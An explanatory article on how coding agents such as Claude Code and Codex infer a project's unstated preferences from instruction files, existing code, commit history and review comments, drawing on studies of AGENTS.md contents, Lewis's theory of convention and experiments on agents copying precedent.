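# How coding agents learn unstated preferences from project instruction files and existing code

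## What instruction files are and what developers put in them

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a software task. A developer types a request, such as "add a page where customers can reset their passwords", and the agent searches the project, writes the code, runs the tests and returns the changed files. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub Copilot.

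The request covers only a small part of what the developer wants. It leaves open which library should send the email, where the new file belongs, whether strings take single or double quotes, and which tests must pass before the work is finished. A colleague with a year on the project would know most of this. An agent has to rely on what people on the project have written down, the existing code, or habits the model acquired in training.

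Developers usually write their guidance for an agent in an instruction file, a text file that the agent's software loads automatically. The two most common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents, after the introductory file that most software projects keep for human readers. The site's short sample has commands for installing the project and running its tests, followed by a few lines on style, such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". The format has no required fields, so developers can include whatever they think an agent needs.

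### How the text reaches the model

A language model on its own can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies the tools for reading files and running commands, prompts the developer for permission when necessary, and assembles everything the model reads. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. They work in a loop in which the model outputs a request for an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action.

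A model can only take into account what is in its context window, which holds the conversation, opened files, command output and the harness's instructions. Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context window. If a developer tells the agent on Tuesday to use a different test command, Wednesday's session starts without that correction unless something carries it over. Instruction files exist largely to carry such corrections over. Anthropic advises developers to add a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when they notice themselves retyping a correction from the last session.

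At the start of a session in Claude Code, this happens:

1. The harness sends the system prompt, which is Anthropic's own set of instructions on using tools, behaving safely and formatting replies.
2. It looks for instruction files, in the order that Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gives. A file managed by the developer's organisation comes first, if there is one. Next comes the user-level file, which the developer keeps in their own settings and which applies to every project. The project's files follow.
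3. For the project's files, it starts at the top of the file system and works down to the folder where the developer launched the program, picking up each CLAUDE.md on the way. A private CLAUDE.local.md, which the developer does not share with the team, follows the shared file in the same folder.
4. It joins all of this text together and passes it to the model as a message in the conversation, after the system prompt. The request joins the same conversation.
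5. Instruction files in folders further down stay out until the agent reads or edits another file in one of those folders. The harness then adds that folder's file.

Step 4 joins the files, so a later file does not delete an earlier one. If the user-level file and the project file disagree, the model receives both instructions. The model receives the files as ordinary text, and nothing in this process forces the agent to follow them.

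The harness loads the project's main instruction file at the start of every session, but source code enters the context only when the agent opens a file or runs a search that returns part of it. As a result, an existing function that shows how the team handles errors can influence the work only if the agent happens to find it.

Codex follows a similar procedure. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, as of May 2026, Codex reads a user-level file first, then at most one instruction file from each folder from the project root down to the current folder. OpenAI's example has three files. The user-level file has the agent run `npm test` after changing any JavaScript and ask before adding a new production dependency. The file at the project root adds an automatic style check before each pull request (a proposed change that others review). The third file, in the payments service's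 folder, calls for `make test-payments` instead of `npm test` and forbids changing API keys without notifying the security channel. When a developer starts Codex in the payments folder, all three files go into the prompt in that order. The prompt then contains both test commands, and OpenAI relies on the model to give precedence to the later one.

By default, Codex stops adding project instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. Since it starts from the root, a very long root file can leave no room for the file closest to the work, which is probably more relevant. Claude Code loads each launch-time file in full up to 4 MiB, but Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because longer files take up context and make the agent less likely to follow the instructions. Recent versions also cut off very long files in subfolders and add a note for the agent to read the rest.

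The instructions an agent loads can also depend on where the developer launches it. According to the AGENTS.md website, agents automatically use the file nearest to the code they are editing. But OpenAI's documentation says Codex assembles its instructions once per run and doesn't check subfolders of the folder it started in. If the developer in OpenAI's example had launched Codex at the project root and asked for a change to payments, Codex would not have loaded the payments rules, although the agent could still have found the file on its own. Claude Code would have loaded a CLAUDE.md from the payments folder as soon as the agent opened another file there.

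Claude Code can also carry preferences between sessions through what Anthropic calls auto memory. The agent writes notes about the developer's working preferences and the corrections it has received. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes' index, whichever comes first, into each new conversation. The notes stay on the developer's machine, so the preferences in them don't reach the developer's colleagues until someone adds them to the shared file.

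### From one file per tool to a shared name

Each tool began with its own format. Copilot reads copilot-instructions.md. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has its own rules files. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, reads CLAUDE.md. A team that used all three had to maintain three files with roughly the same content, or make two of them point to the third.

AGENTS.md is an attempt to replace these with one filename that any tool can look for. OpenAI (2025) dates its release to August 2025 and says it was made to give Codex a predictable place to find a project's conventions and build steps. The format's website credits its origin to Amp, Cursor, Factory and Google's Jules as well as Codex. In December 2025 OpenAI contributed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI co-founded it with Anthropic and the payments company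 Block, with the stated aim of preventing any single company from controlling the format's direction.

Anthropic's Claude Code added support for AGENTS.md nine months later, in version 2.1.277, released in September 2026. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it (the user-level file does not count). A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md therefore stops the shared file from loading in their own sessions, unless they change a setting to make Claude Code read both. Earlier versions read AGENTS.md only if a CLAUDE.md imported it, so in experiments from 2025 and most of 2026, rules for Claude Code had to be in CLAUDE.md or be imported by it.

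Software developer Almir Sarajčić (2026) argues in *I don't want AGENTS.md* that the shared name has achieved little because the format standardises only a filename and leaves each harness to decide how to find, combine and interpret the files. For example, some harnesses insert another file when its path is preceded by an @ sign, while others document no such feature. The loading rules of Codex and Claude Code support his argument. He also objects to using one file for every agent, since an agent that reviews code should not inherit the instructions of the agent that wrote it. That seems right for teams that split work among specialised agents, but the objection is weaker for an instruction such as "run `make build`", which applies whichever agent does the work.

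Developers have adopted the format anyway. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted about 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, compared with about 20,000 in August 2025. A repository contains a project's files and their change history. Sharma used GitHub's code search and excluded archived repositories and forks (copies of other people's repositories). This count can include many files from one project, because a large project may keep one in each of its components. OpenAI's main repository once held 88. Sharma therefore ran a second search for top-level files only, which are limited to one per repository, and found 719,000.

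The starting figure is less reliable than the final one because Sharma did not count the files in August 2025. He took the early values from Internet Archive copies of the AGENTS.md website, which shows the result of the same search on its front page. Every copy from 18 August to 2 December 2025 shows "over 20k", and every copy from January 2026 onward shows "over 60k", so the site's owners were clearly not updating the number as it changed. "About seventyfold in fifteen months" is a fair description, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the starting figure is a rounded minimum. Growth may also have slowed. Seventyfold growth averages about a third per month, while the 46% increase that Sharma measured between September and November 2026 is closer to a fifth per month. CLAUDE.md grew slightly faster over those two months, from 700,000 files to 1.1 million, and slightly more repositories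 have a top-level CLAUDE.md than a top-level AGENTS.md.

Many of these repositories are small or personal, so Sharma also checked the 100 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. In November 2026, 52 of them had an instruction file of any kind. The first to add one was microsoft/vscode, Microsoft's code editor, with a Copilot file in November 2024. Only 21 of the 52 had one by the end of 2025. The Linux kernel added an AGENTS.md in autumn 2026, and around the same time the Codex repository deleted its root AGENTS.md and the rest of its local guidance for agents.

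### What the files contain

The largest study of what instruction files contain is *Agent READMEs*, by Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025). They started with repositories to which coding agents were known to have contributed, kept those with at least five stars, and collected 2,303 files from the top level of 1,925 of them: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for Copilot. The files are typically short, with a median of 535 words for Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and about 336 for Codex. They usually have one main heading with six or seven sections under it.

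Two people independently read a random sample of 332 files and marked which of 16 kinds of content each one contained. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. Most files contained several kinds.

| Kind of content | Share of the 332 files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as the use of version control | 65.1% |
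| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Maintenance | 44.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 38.9% |
| Role and behaviour of the agent | 24.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers use the files to get agents working but include few guardrails on the security or speed of the code agents write. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is less certain, because a project may handle security through automated scanners or a separate policy document, and the study looked only at instruction files in the top-level folder. Still, these files usually don't mention security, so an agent has to infer the developer's unstated security preferences from the code or fall back on its defaults.

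The categories are also broad. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, point out that a line about testing may mean very different things, such as running the existing tests, adopting a particular test framework or writing new tests. They cite a study by Ardic and colleagues of popular repositories with agent-written pull requests, in which 249 of 300 had test commands in their instruction files, while guidance on test strategy or on naming tests was much rarer. So the 75.9% at the top of the table probably reflects commands to run more than views about what makes a good test. Instruction files contain less about a team's preferences, which are harder for a newcomer to guess, than the category names suggest.

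*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) examined older and more popular projects. Of 10,000 GitHub repositories selected from a ranking by popularity and maturity, only 466, or about 5%, had an instruction file. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues then sorted the main headings of the AGENTS.md files by topic. Coding conventions had the most headings, with 50, followed by contribution guidelines with 48 and architecture or project structure with 47. Security had six. The ranking differs from the one in *Agent READMEs*, partly because counting headings misses guidance placed in a section on another topic, but both studies found little about security. Both teams collected their files in 2025, before most of the files Sharma counted had been written, and developers who adopted instruction files later may write them differently.

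Much of this content repeats what an agent could find out for itself. In *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, Steve Kearns of the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) proposes checking whether knowing each line would change what the agent does. The instruction file for Kubo, a program written in Go, passes this test when it specifies `make build` instead of the usual `go build`, because the project's own command supplies settings that the build requires. Even an experienced Go programmer could wrongly use `go build`. Another example comes from Gutenberg, the WordPress editor, where packages are arranged in layers and lower layers must not depend on higher ones. An agent might learn this only after writing plausible code that breaks the rule.

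By this standard, an overview of the system or a list of folders is a weak use of space, yet 59% of the sampled files have an overview and 68% describe the architecture. Some of those descriptions will contain useful rules like Gutenberg's. The tools may encourage the habit. Claude Code's `/init` command analyses the codebase and writes a first CLAUDE.md from what it finds, so the file mostly restates the code. Anthropic tells developers to refine it with things the agent would not discover on its own, and offers another command that proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews.

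Instruction files tend to grow over time. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined file histories and found that between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). A typical commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. They also read 100 later commits by hand and found that 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones, while deletions were the rarest of the three. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found less change in the mature projects they studied, where half of the 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed since their creation. In both cases, old instructions may be outdated, because people add a rule when something goes wrong and seldom check whether earlier ones still hold.

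How people phrase the lines varies as much as what they cover. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read the 50 sections on conventions closely and found five styles:

- **Descriptive** lines report a fact about the project: "This project uses the Linux Kernel Style Guideline."
- **Prescriptive** lines give an order: "Follow the existing code style and conventions."
- **Prohibitive** lines rule something out: "Never commit directly to the main branch."
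- **Explanatory** lines add a reason: "Avoid hard-coded waits to prevent timing issues in CI environments." (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of each change.)
- **Conditional** lines apply in a particular situation: "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs."

Some styles require more interpretation than others. An agent can obey the line about the main branch without knowing anything else about the project. The descriptive line gives no order, so the agent has to infer that new code should follow the same guideline. The reason in the explanatory line could help the agent with a case the writer did not foresee, such as another cause of timing problems.

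The prescriptive example reads like a firm rule, but it states no preference, so the agent has to look for one in the code. Kearns lists this kind of line among the vague instructions, because a codebase often holds several ways of doing the same thing and the line does not identify which one to copy. He recommends naming a file, for instance by telling the agent that new request handlers should follow `services/api/routes/users.py`, including its validation and error handling. If the instructions don't name a file, the agent has to work out which of the existing patterns the team means to keep.

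## Rules, descriptions, conventions and accidents in a codebase

A team has usually agreed on only some of the patterns in its code. Others exist because one person was in a hurry, or because someone pasted the same lines into six files. An agent reads all of them as the same kind of text. Instruction files have a similar problem, because they mix real instructions with descriptions of the code that are worded like instructions.

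Take an invented example, the refund project. A small company runs a payments service in Python, and a developer types the request "add a refund endpoint". (An endpoint is an address at which a web service accepts one kind of request.) The project has these features:

- Every module stores money as a whole number of cents, so $12.50 is 1250.
- Every module reports what it is doing through Python's logging module, which can attach a time and a severity to each message.
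- The instruction file contains the line "Use print() for messages". The line was accurate when someone wrote it. The team moved to logging a year later and nobody edited the file.
- The instruction file also contains the line "Run `make test` before you finish".
- The team does not want new dependencies, meaning outside libraries that the project must install and keep up to date. Nobody has written this down.
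- The existing charge endpoint checks the amount, calls the payment provider and then saves a record.
- Six files begin by importing a module they never use, because their author started each one from a copy of the last.
- One function turns the provider's error codes into messages for customers through a chain of nine if-else branches, where a lookup table would do.

The agent receives the request, the file and whatever code it opens. It doesn't receive the explanations in this list.

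### What people wrote down

The request is the best evidence of what the developer wants, because they just wrote it for this task. But it is short and leaves out details. For example, "Add a refund endpoint" doesn't specify whether to allow partial refunds, whether amounts should be in cents, or how to handle logging and dependencies. An agent goes wrong if it assumes the developer has no preference about these details.

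A standing rule, such as the line about `make test`, tells the agent what to do in every session. It is good evidence because someone took the trouble to write it for tasks they could not foresee. It can also mislead, because the writer usually had a particular situation in mind and did not state the rule's limits. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a rule into four parts: the behaviour it asks for, the files it governs, the condition that triggers it, and any exception. Its example is "For new tests, use pytest" (pytest is a testing tool). An agent that rewrote all the old tests to use pytest would be following the requested behaviour but missing the condition that limits it to new tests.

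Standing rules also appear outside instruction files. The contribution guide for Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. In one run that He and colleagues describe, Qwen 3.5 Flash added a feature to Jinja, wrote tests for it, updated the documentation inside the code and passed all 171 functional checks, but did not update the changelog, which the task description had not mentioned.

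Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, explain that a line like "Use print() for messages" is often a description phrased as a command, because it records how the code looked when someone wrote it. They contrast "Run the tests before you commit", which is a rule, with "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can check against the code. A useful test is whether a change to the code could make the line false. People can disobey an order to run the tests, but no code change makes it false, whereas "Use print() for messages" became false when the team switched to logging.

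Grammar doesn't settle whether a line is a rule or a description. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found the reverse case, a statement that a project uses the Linux kernel's style guideline, whose writer presumably wanted agents to follow that guideline. A mismatch between the file and the code is ambiguous too. If the refund team had decided last week to move from logging to print, the file and the code would look exactly as they do now, but the file would be correct and the code out of date. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that a written rule and old code can hold different versions of the same fact, with nothing to mark which is current.

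### Precedents, conventions and mere regularities

A precedent is existing code that shows how someone made a similar choice before. The charge endpoint is the obvious precedent for refunds. It is evidence because someone on this project faced nearly the same problem, and their solution has been running since. A precedent misleads when the two cases differ in a way that matters. For example, a provider might confirm charges at once but refunds only days later. Saving the record last would then be right for charges but wrong for refunds.

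An agent can also read a precedent too narrowly. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units a language model reads, repairs malformed characters before retrying the split, and a comment in the code explains why. He and colleagues report a run in which DeepSeek V4 Flash added a second way of splitting text. It kept the repair in the old path but omitted it from the new one, and the code still passed all 18 functional checks. A reader has to infer from the comment and the surrounding calls that the repair belonged wherever text reached the same underlying encoder.

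When many pieces of code agree, it is tempting to call the pattern a convention. The philosopher David Lewis drew the line more strictly in his book *Convention* (1969), and his account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Everybody eats and sleeps, but those regularities are not conventions. Driving on the right is one, because people do it in order to match what other drivers do, and the left would have served. On Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five things hold and everyone knows that they hold:

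1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that each person would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

Storing money as integer cents is a good example of a convention. If a refund endpoint sent 12.5 to a module expecting cents, the customer would get about 12 cents instead of $12.50, so no developer wants to depart from the pattern. The project could instead have stored decimal dollars everywhere, and then a lone module working in cents would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred. The alternative doesn't have to be equally good. Floating-point dollars introduce rounding errors, but a developer on a project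 that used them throughout would still have reason to match the existing code.

The unused import meets only the condition that everyone conforms. A seventh file without it would surprise nobody and break nothing. Nobody chose this regularity, and it reflects how the author started new files, not how they want the next one to look.

An agent has trouble telling these two apart because the code directly shows only conformity. The other four conditions concern what people expect and prefer, so the agent needs evidence of what happens when somebody departs from the pattern, such as a reviewer sending back a change that used dollars, a test that fails on non-integer amounts, or a later commit that converts a stray module to cents. Several philosophers object that Lewis's definition leaves out that people *should* follow a convention and that breaking it draws some kind of sanction. Lewis anticipated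 this objection in his book, arguing that conventions tend to become norms anyway because people who depart from them frustrate what others expect and want. Under either view, a correction in code review gives an agent better evidence of a convention than ten more files that conform.

Margaret Gilbert objects that there can be a convention of sending thank-you notes even where few people still send them. A team may likewise expect tests with every change although half of its past changes came without any, and an agent that only counted would conclude that tests are optional. Wayne Davis objects that conventions of fashion solve no coordination problem, because we mostly don't care how other people dress. The choice between single and double quotes is closer to fashion than to the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A project can still have a convention about quotes, in the ordinary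 sense that contributors expect one another to follow it, but someone who breaks it gets a review comment, whereas a mistake over cents makes the software pay out the wrong amount.

Logging falls between the two. Using a print statement instead of the logger doesn't break any calculation, but someone investigating a failed refund will search the log and find nothing, so the team has a practical reason to expect one another to use the logger.

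*Convention for One Thought* extends the idea of convention to a single person by treating some patterns of behaviour as ways to coordinate with one's past and future selves. A developer who works alone and names every test file the same way, so as to find it next month, can reasonably be described as following such a convention. An agent therefore can't dismiss a pattern as mere habit just because only one person wrote it.

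RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, searches a project for conventions before any task begins. One of their examples shows how much checking a single pattern can require. In Jinja, the template functions `first` and `random` both return a configurable "undefined" value for an empty list. RepoNorm's first hypothesis was that every function that reduces a list to one value does this. It then searched for counterexamples and found `sum`, which normally returns zero, and `join`, which returns an empty string. The revised version covers only functions that pick an element out of a list: `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`.

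This procedure correctly identifies where a regularity applies, but it still mostly shows only that the code conforms to it. RepoNorm reflects this in its labels, marking a norm as "required" or "recommended" when a written source supports it and as "observed" when only code does. In a sample of the norms it acquired with its default settings, 86% were correct.

The team's dislike of new dependencies is also a convention if its members expect it of one another, but its only trace in the codebase is a short list of installed libraries. Teams mostly express preferences of this kind in discussion. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) describes how design decisions appear in review comments on proposed changes, where one comment may mix several concerns, the same concern may recur across separate discussions, and a reviewer may propose a solution without giving the reason. For example,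 a reviewer who asks "Can we do this without the extra package?" could be stating a policy or commenting only on that package.

### What the model brings with it

A model's default preference is what it writes when the request, the instruction file and the code all leave a choice open. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. With no existing endpoint to copy, each of the four agents named a true-or-false field `completed` rather than `is_completed` in all 15 runs. Such a default is weak evidence about the developer, because at best it matches common practice, which this developer may share. Once the name is in the code, it misleads readers, who can't see that nobody on the project picked it.

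One choice of this kind in the refund project is the name of the field that holds the customer's reason for a refund. The rest are classified as follows.

| Feature of the refund project | Kind | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Add a refund endpoint" | Request | The task, and almost nothing about how to do it |
| "Run `make test` before you finish" | Standing rule | An order that applies to this session too |
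| "Use print() for messages" | Description phrased as a command, now a stale line | A claim to check against the code |
| Money in integer cents | Convention | A form that other modules depend on |
| Messages through logging | Convention | A form that people on the project expect |
| No new dependencies | Unwritten convention | A short list of libraries, which could have other causes |
| The steps of the charge endpoint | Precedent | A starting point, if refunds work the same way |
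| The unused import | Regularity nobody chose | Nothing worth copying |
| The name of the refund-reason field | Default preference | No guidance, so the model's habit decides |
| The chain of nine branches | Precedent, possibly with a constraint behind it | A form to copy, with no reason attached |

### The argument from a world people have shaped

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that an agent can infer what people want from what they have left behind. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have knocked this one over by now, so she probably does care. The robot can't learn whether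 she likes walking on the carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

The argument also explains why requests are so short. People forget to state a preference that their surroundings already satisfy. The developer doesn't mention cents because every amount they see is in cents.

In the formal version, the robot tries out different guesses about what Alice values. Each guess θ is a set of weights on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For each guess, the robot adds up the probability of every path Alice could have taken that ends in the state it now sees, s₀:

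p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ), over all paths that end in s₀

It then picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely. To work out how likely a path is, it assumes that Alice's chance of taking an action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ)), where Q measures how well things are likely to go, by her own values, after that action. This means she nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random between two that are about equally good.

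Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds. Their robot went around the vase without any instruction to do so. In another world it saw two apples in a basket near some trees, received no task at all, and picked more apples. They describe the work as a proof of concept with unrealistic assumptions, and the inference rests on several premises:

1. A person acted in this environment before the robot arrived.
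2. That person acted roughly in line with their own preferences.
3. They had been acting for long enough, and the robot has about the right idea of how long.
4. The robot knows how the environment works, so it can separate what the person brought about from what would have happened anyway.

A failed test exposed another condition. When the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, the robot inferred almost nothing about vases and broke it. An intact vase is informative only if she had occasion to break it. (The robot avoided the vase once the researchers stopped telling it where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase.)

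The refund project's handling of money meets all of these conditions. Several people wrote modules that work with amounts, and each could have used dollars, but none did. The short dependency list is harder to interpret. If no past task called for a library, the agent can learn little from the list's shortness, as with the distant vase. But if someone wrote two hundred lines by hand to parse a file format for which a popular library exists, that person could have added a dependency and didn't, so the agent should suspect a reason.

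### Where code breaks the premises

Legacy shortcuts make it harder to assume that people acted in line with their preferences. A developer who hard-codes a tax rate the night before a launch is acting sensibly on a preference for launching on time, but that doesn't explain why the shortcut is still there three years later. In Shah and colleagues' model, reward depends on the state of the world and not on the action, so the effort of changing something doesn't reduce the reward. If Alice had time to clear up a mess and didn't, the model therefore suggests that she doesn't mind it. But programmers often leave code they dislike in place because changing it takes a day and might break something.

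Copied code can make a convention look better supported than it is. Six files with the same unused import reflect one decision, copied five times. RepoNorm accounts for this when it weighs support for a convention. In Jinja, `min` and `max` share a helper function, so their matching behaviour on an empty list does not count as two independent cases. An agent that skims twenty matching search results can mistake copies for independent evidence unless it checks where the matches came from.

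A half-finished migration is worse, because the majority pattern is the wrong one to follow. Suppose the refund team had converted three of its twelve modules from print to logging and meant to convert the rest. The other nine would still use print, the practice the team was abandoning. Shah and colleagues raise the same worry about their method, that an observer who sees only part of a long plan may infer the wrong goals.

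The robot sees a room at a single moment and has to simulate its past, whereas most software projects record their past in Git, the usual program for tracking changes. If the three newest commits all replace print with logging, the project is clearly moving to logging. RepoNorm consults this history to answer specific questions about a candidate convention, and sorts the changes it finds into types that include support, contradiction and replacement. Its rules don't allow history alone to establish a convention, since an old change may describe a practice the project has since dropped.

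Inferring preferences from existing code assumes that a person wrote it, but earlier agents may have written some of it. Shah and colleagues note that we want oxygen in the atmosphere although no human effort put it there, so their method would not infer that preference. Agent-written code leads to the opposite error, inferring a preference nobody had. If an agent wrote the charge endpoint last month using its own defaults, the agent now adding refunds may mistake those defaults for the team's preferences. Human review restores some of the evidence, because a developer who read the change and merged it at least tolerated it. However, tolerating a field name is only weak evidence of wanting it everywhere.

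Inferred preferences can also conflict with the task, because preferences inferred from the present state favour keeping things as they are, while requests are nearly always for a change. Shah and colleagues simply combined the two in a weighted sum, and suggested separating what Alice was trying to do from the conditions she maintained while doing it. In the refund project, charging customers is the activity and using cents is the condition to maintain, so a refund endpoint should also use cents. Shah and colleagues also suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about a conflict and ask her what she wants.

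### The if-else chain

The chain of nine branches is the hardest feature to classify. Zhu and colleagues use a similar example to show what code leaves out. They note that a project may have an if-else chain instead of a lookup table because of an earlier requirement or because its author preferred chains. In the refund project, the order of the branches might matter because two error codes overlap, or an auditor might have asked for a separate line to test for each code. It's also possible that the person who wrote the chain writes everything that way.

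Lewis's account doesn't help much, since no other module depends on this function's internal structure. By the reasoning in Shah and colleagues' model, the chain reveals little about why the author chose it. An author with no preference was about as likely to write a chain as a table, while a constraint would have made a chain almost certain. Seeing a chain therefore at most doubles the odds of a constraint relative to indifference, and doesn't change them relative to a habit of always writing chains. A comment like the one in Tiktoken would settle the question, and a commit that replaced a table with the chain might too.

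Without either, keeping the chain is the safer choice. If the chain was only a habit, adding a tenth branch for refund errors is slightly clumsy, but converting the whole thing to a table could remove a constraint that nobody wrote down. Agents already tend to copy existing code. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, they chose a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs when the project had no endpoints to imitate, and in none of 60 when every endpoint used a chain. But if the agent writes a second chain for refunds, the next agent will find two chains, even though the second was written only to match the first.

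## What agents take from existing code

Software could learn a project's conventions from its code long before coding agents existed. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014), Allamanis, Barr and colleagues presented Naturalize, a tool that suggested names and formatting to match the rest of a project. They designed it to learn unwritten conventions, because an ordinary code formatter can only enforce rules that somebody has written down. Conventions mattered to working programmers, and 38% of the 169 Microsoft code reviews that the researchers read contained feedback about them.

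In one of their examples, a Microsoft developer submitted code with a parameter named `res`, which held the results of a query. A reviewer objected, and the developer renamed it `queryResults`. Naturalize handles a name like this in three steps:

1. It takes the words and symbols on either side of `res` and looks for other names that appear in the same surroundings elsewhere in the project.
2. It substitutes each of these names and scores the result. The score of a piece of code *y* with N words and symbols is s(y) = (1/N) log P(y), where P(y) is the probability of *y* under a statistical model of the project's code. The model predicts each word or symbol from the four before it.
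3. It subtracts the original code's score from each replacement's score, and suggests a replacement only if the difference is large enough.

Naturalize scores a name based on the code around it, so the most common name doesn't always score highest. For example, programmers often use `i`, but rarely for the results of a query. Naturalize makes no suggestion where a project is inconsistent, as the Microsoft code was about putting a space inside empty braces.

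In a test on ten popular Java projects, the tool suggested names for each file after training on the project's other files. When it offered suggestions in half of the possible places, its top suggestion matched the programmer's own name 94% of the time. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), this approach is attractive because a team can find out which conventions its code follows without first defining rules.

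But the code can differ from what the team wants. Allamanis and colleagues used Naturalize's suggestions to propose renaming a variable from `e` to `t` in JUnit, a testing framework. The developers refused because their convention was `e`. When Allamanis and colleagues showed them the code that had led to the suggestion, the developers changed that code instead. Naturalize had correctly identified the naming pattern in the code, but the pattern no longer followed the team's convention.

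Unlike Naturalize, a coding agent has to choose a name for the variable even when the project's files don't agree on one. Nobody has programmed it with a formula for weighing one file against another, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how it chooses.

### Six choices with no wrong answer

The most detailed experiment so far is *Precedent or Intent?*, in which Zhu and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The researchers built a small Python web service for managing tasks and projects. It had six endpoints, each in its own file: three to create, update and list tasks, and the same three for projects. They then asked each agent to add an endpoint that fetches a single task.

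Zhu and colleagues studied six coding choices that the request left open, one at a time. Their hidden tests accepted either option for each choice, and a separate program recorded which one the agent used. They ran every combination of agent, choice and condition 15 times, each on a fresh copy of the project. Including later checks on open-source code, the study had 5,625 trials.

The first stage measured the agents' default preferences. Zhu and colleagues deleted all six endpoints, so the agents had nothing similar to imitate. The agents chose the option in the middle column below in 359 of 360 runs. The exception was one Sonnet run on the priority labels.

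| Choice | What the agents did by default | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Form of ID numbers | A number, `1` | Text, `"1"` |
| Style of field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Names of true-or-false fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the response | The task's fields on their own | The fields inside a `data` wrapper |
| Handling a missing task | Return a "not found" response on the spot | Raise an error for a central handler |
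| Turning priorities into labels | A lookup table | An if-else chain |

Each default is the most direct way to do the job in Python. The agents returned the ID as the database stored it, added no wrapper and used the shorter name. The empty project still had its data model, with whole-number IDs, so these preferences may not hold for other tasks or projects.

Next, Zhu and colleagues put the six endpoints back, all using the option the agents had avoided. The agents now followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs (by coincidence the same figure). A preference that looked almost fixed in an empty project had practically no influence once every file used the other option.

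### When the files disagree

Real projects are less uniform, so the second stage also mixed the two options. In some conditions, one, two or all three of the task files used a designated alternative while the project files did not. In others, only the project files used it. The table pools results from the four agents, with 60 runs in nearly every cell.

| Alternative | One task file | Two task files | All three task files | All three project files |
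|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text IDs | 13 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| `projectId` style | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| `is_` prefix | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| `data` wrapper | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| Central error handler | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Lookup table | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| All six | 74 (21%) | 175 (49%) | 347 (96%) | 13 (4%) |

The gap between the last two columns is the clearest result. Three task files and three project files are the same amount of evidence, yet the agents nearly always followed the task files. If anything, the 4% overstates the project files' influence, because seven of those 13 runs used a lookup table, which the agents prefer anyway. In those seven, the project files may only have moved the agents back towards their default.

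Sonnet matched the task files even when conflicting project files were in its context. Zhu and colleagues checked 45 Sonnet runs in which some or all of the project files used text IDs. Those files appeared in the visible context every time, and in 22 runs the transcript included explicit discussion of the conflicting formats.

Agents need more files to agree on some conventions than on others before they follow them. One file was sometimes enough for an agent to use the central error handler, but agents used the `is_` prefix only when all three files did. This may be because the true-or-false field was new to the project, so the agent had to extend a naming pattern to it, which may take more evidence than reusing an existing line.

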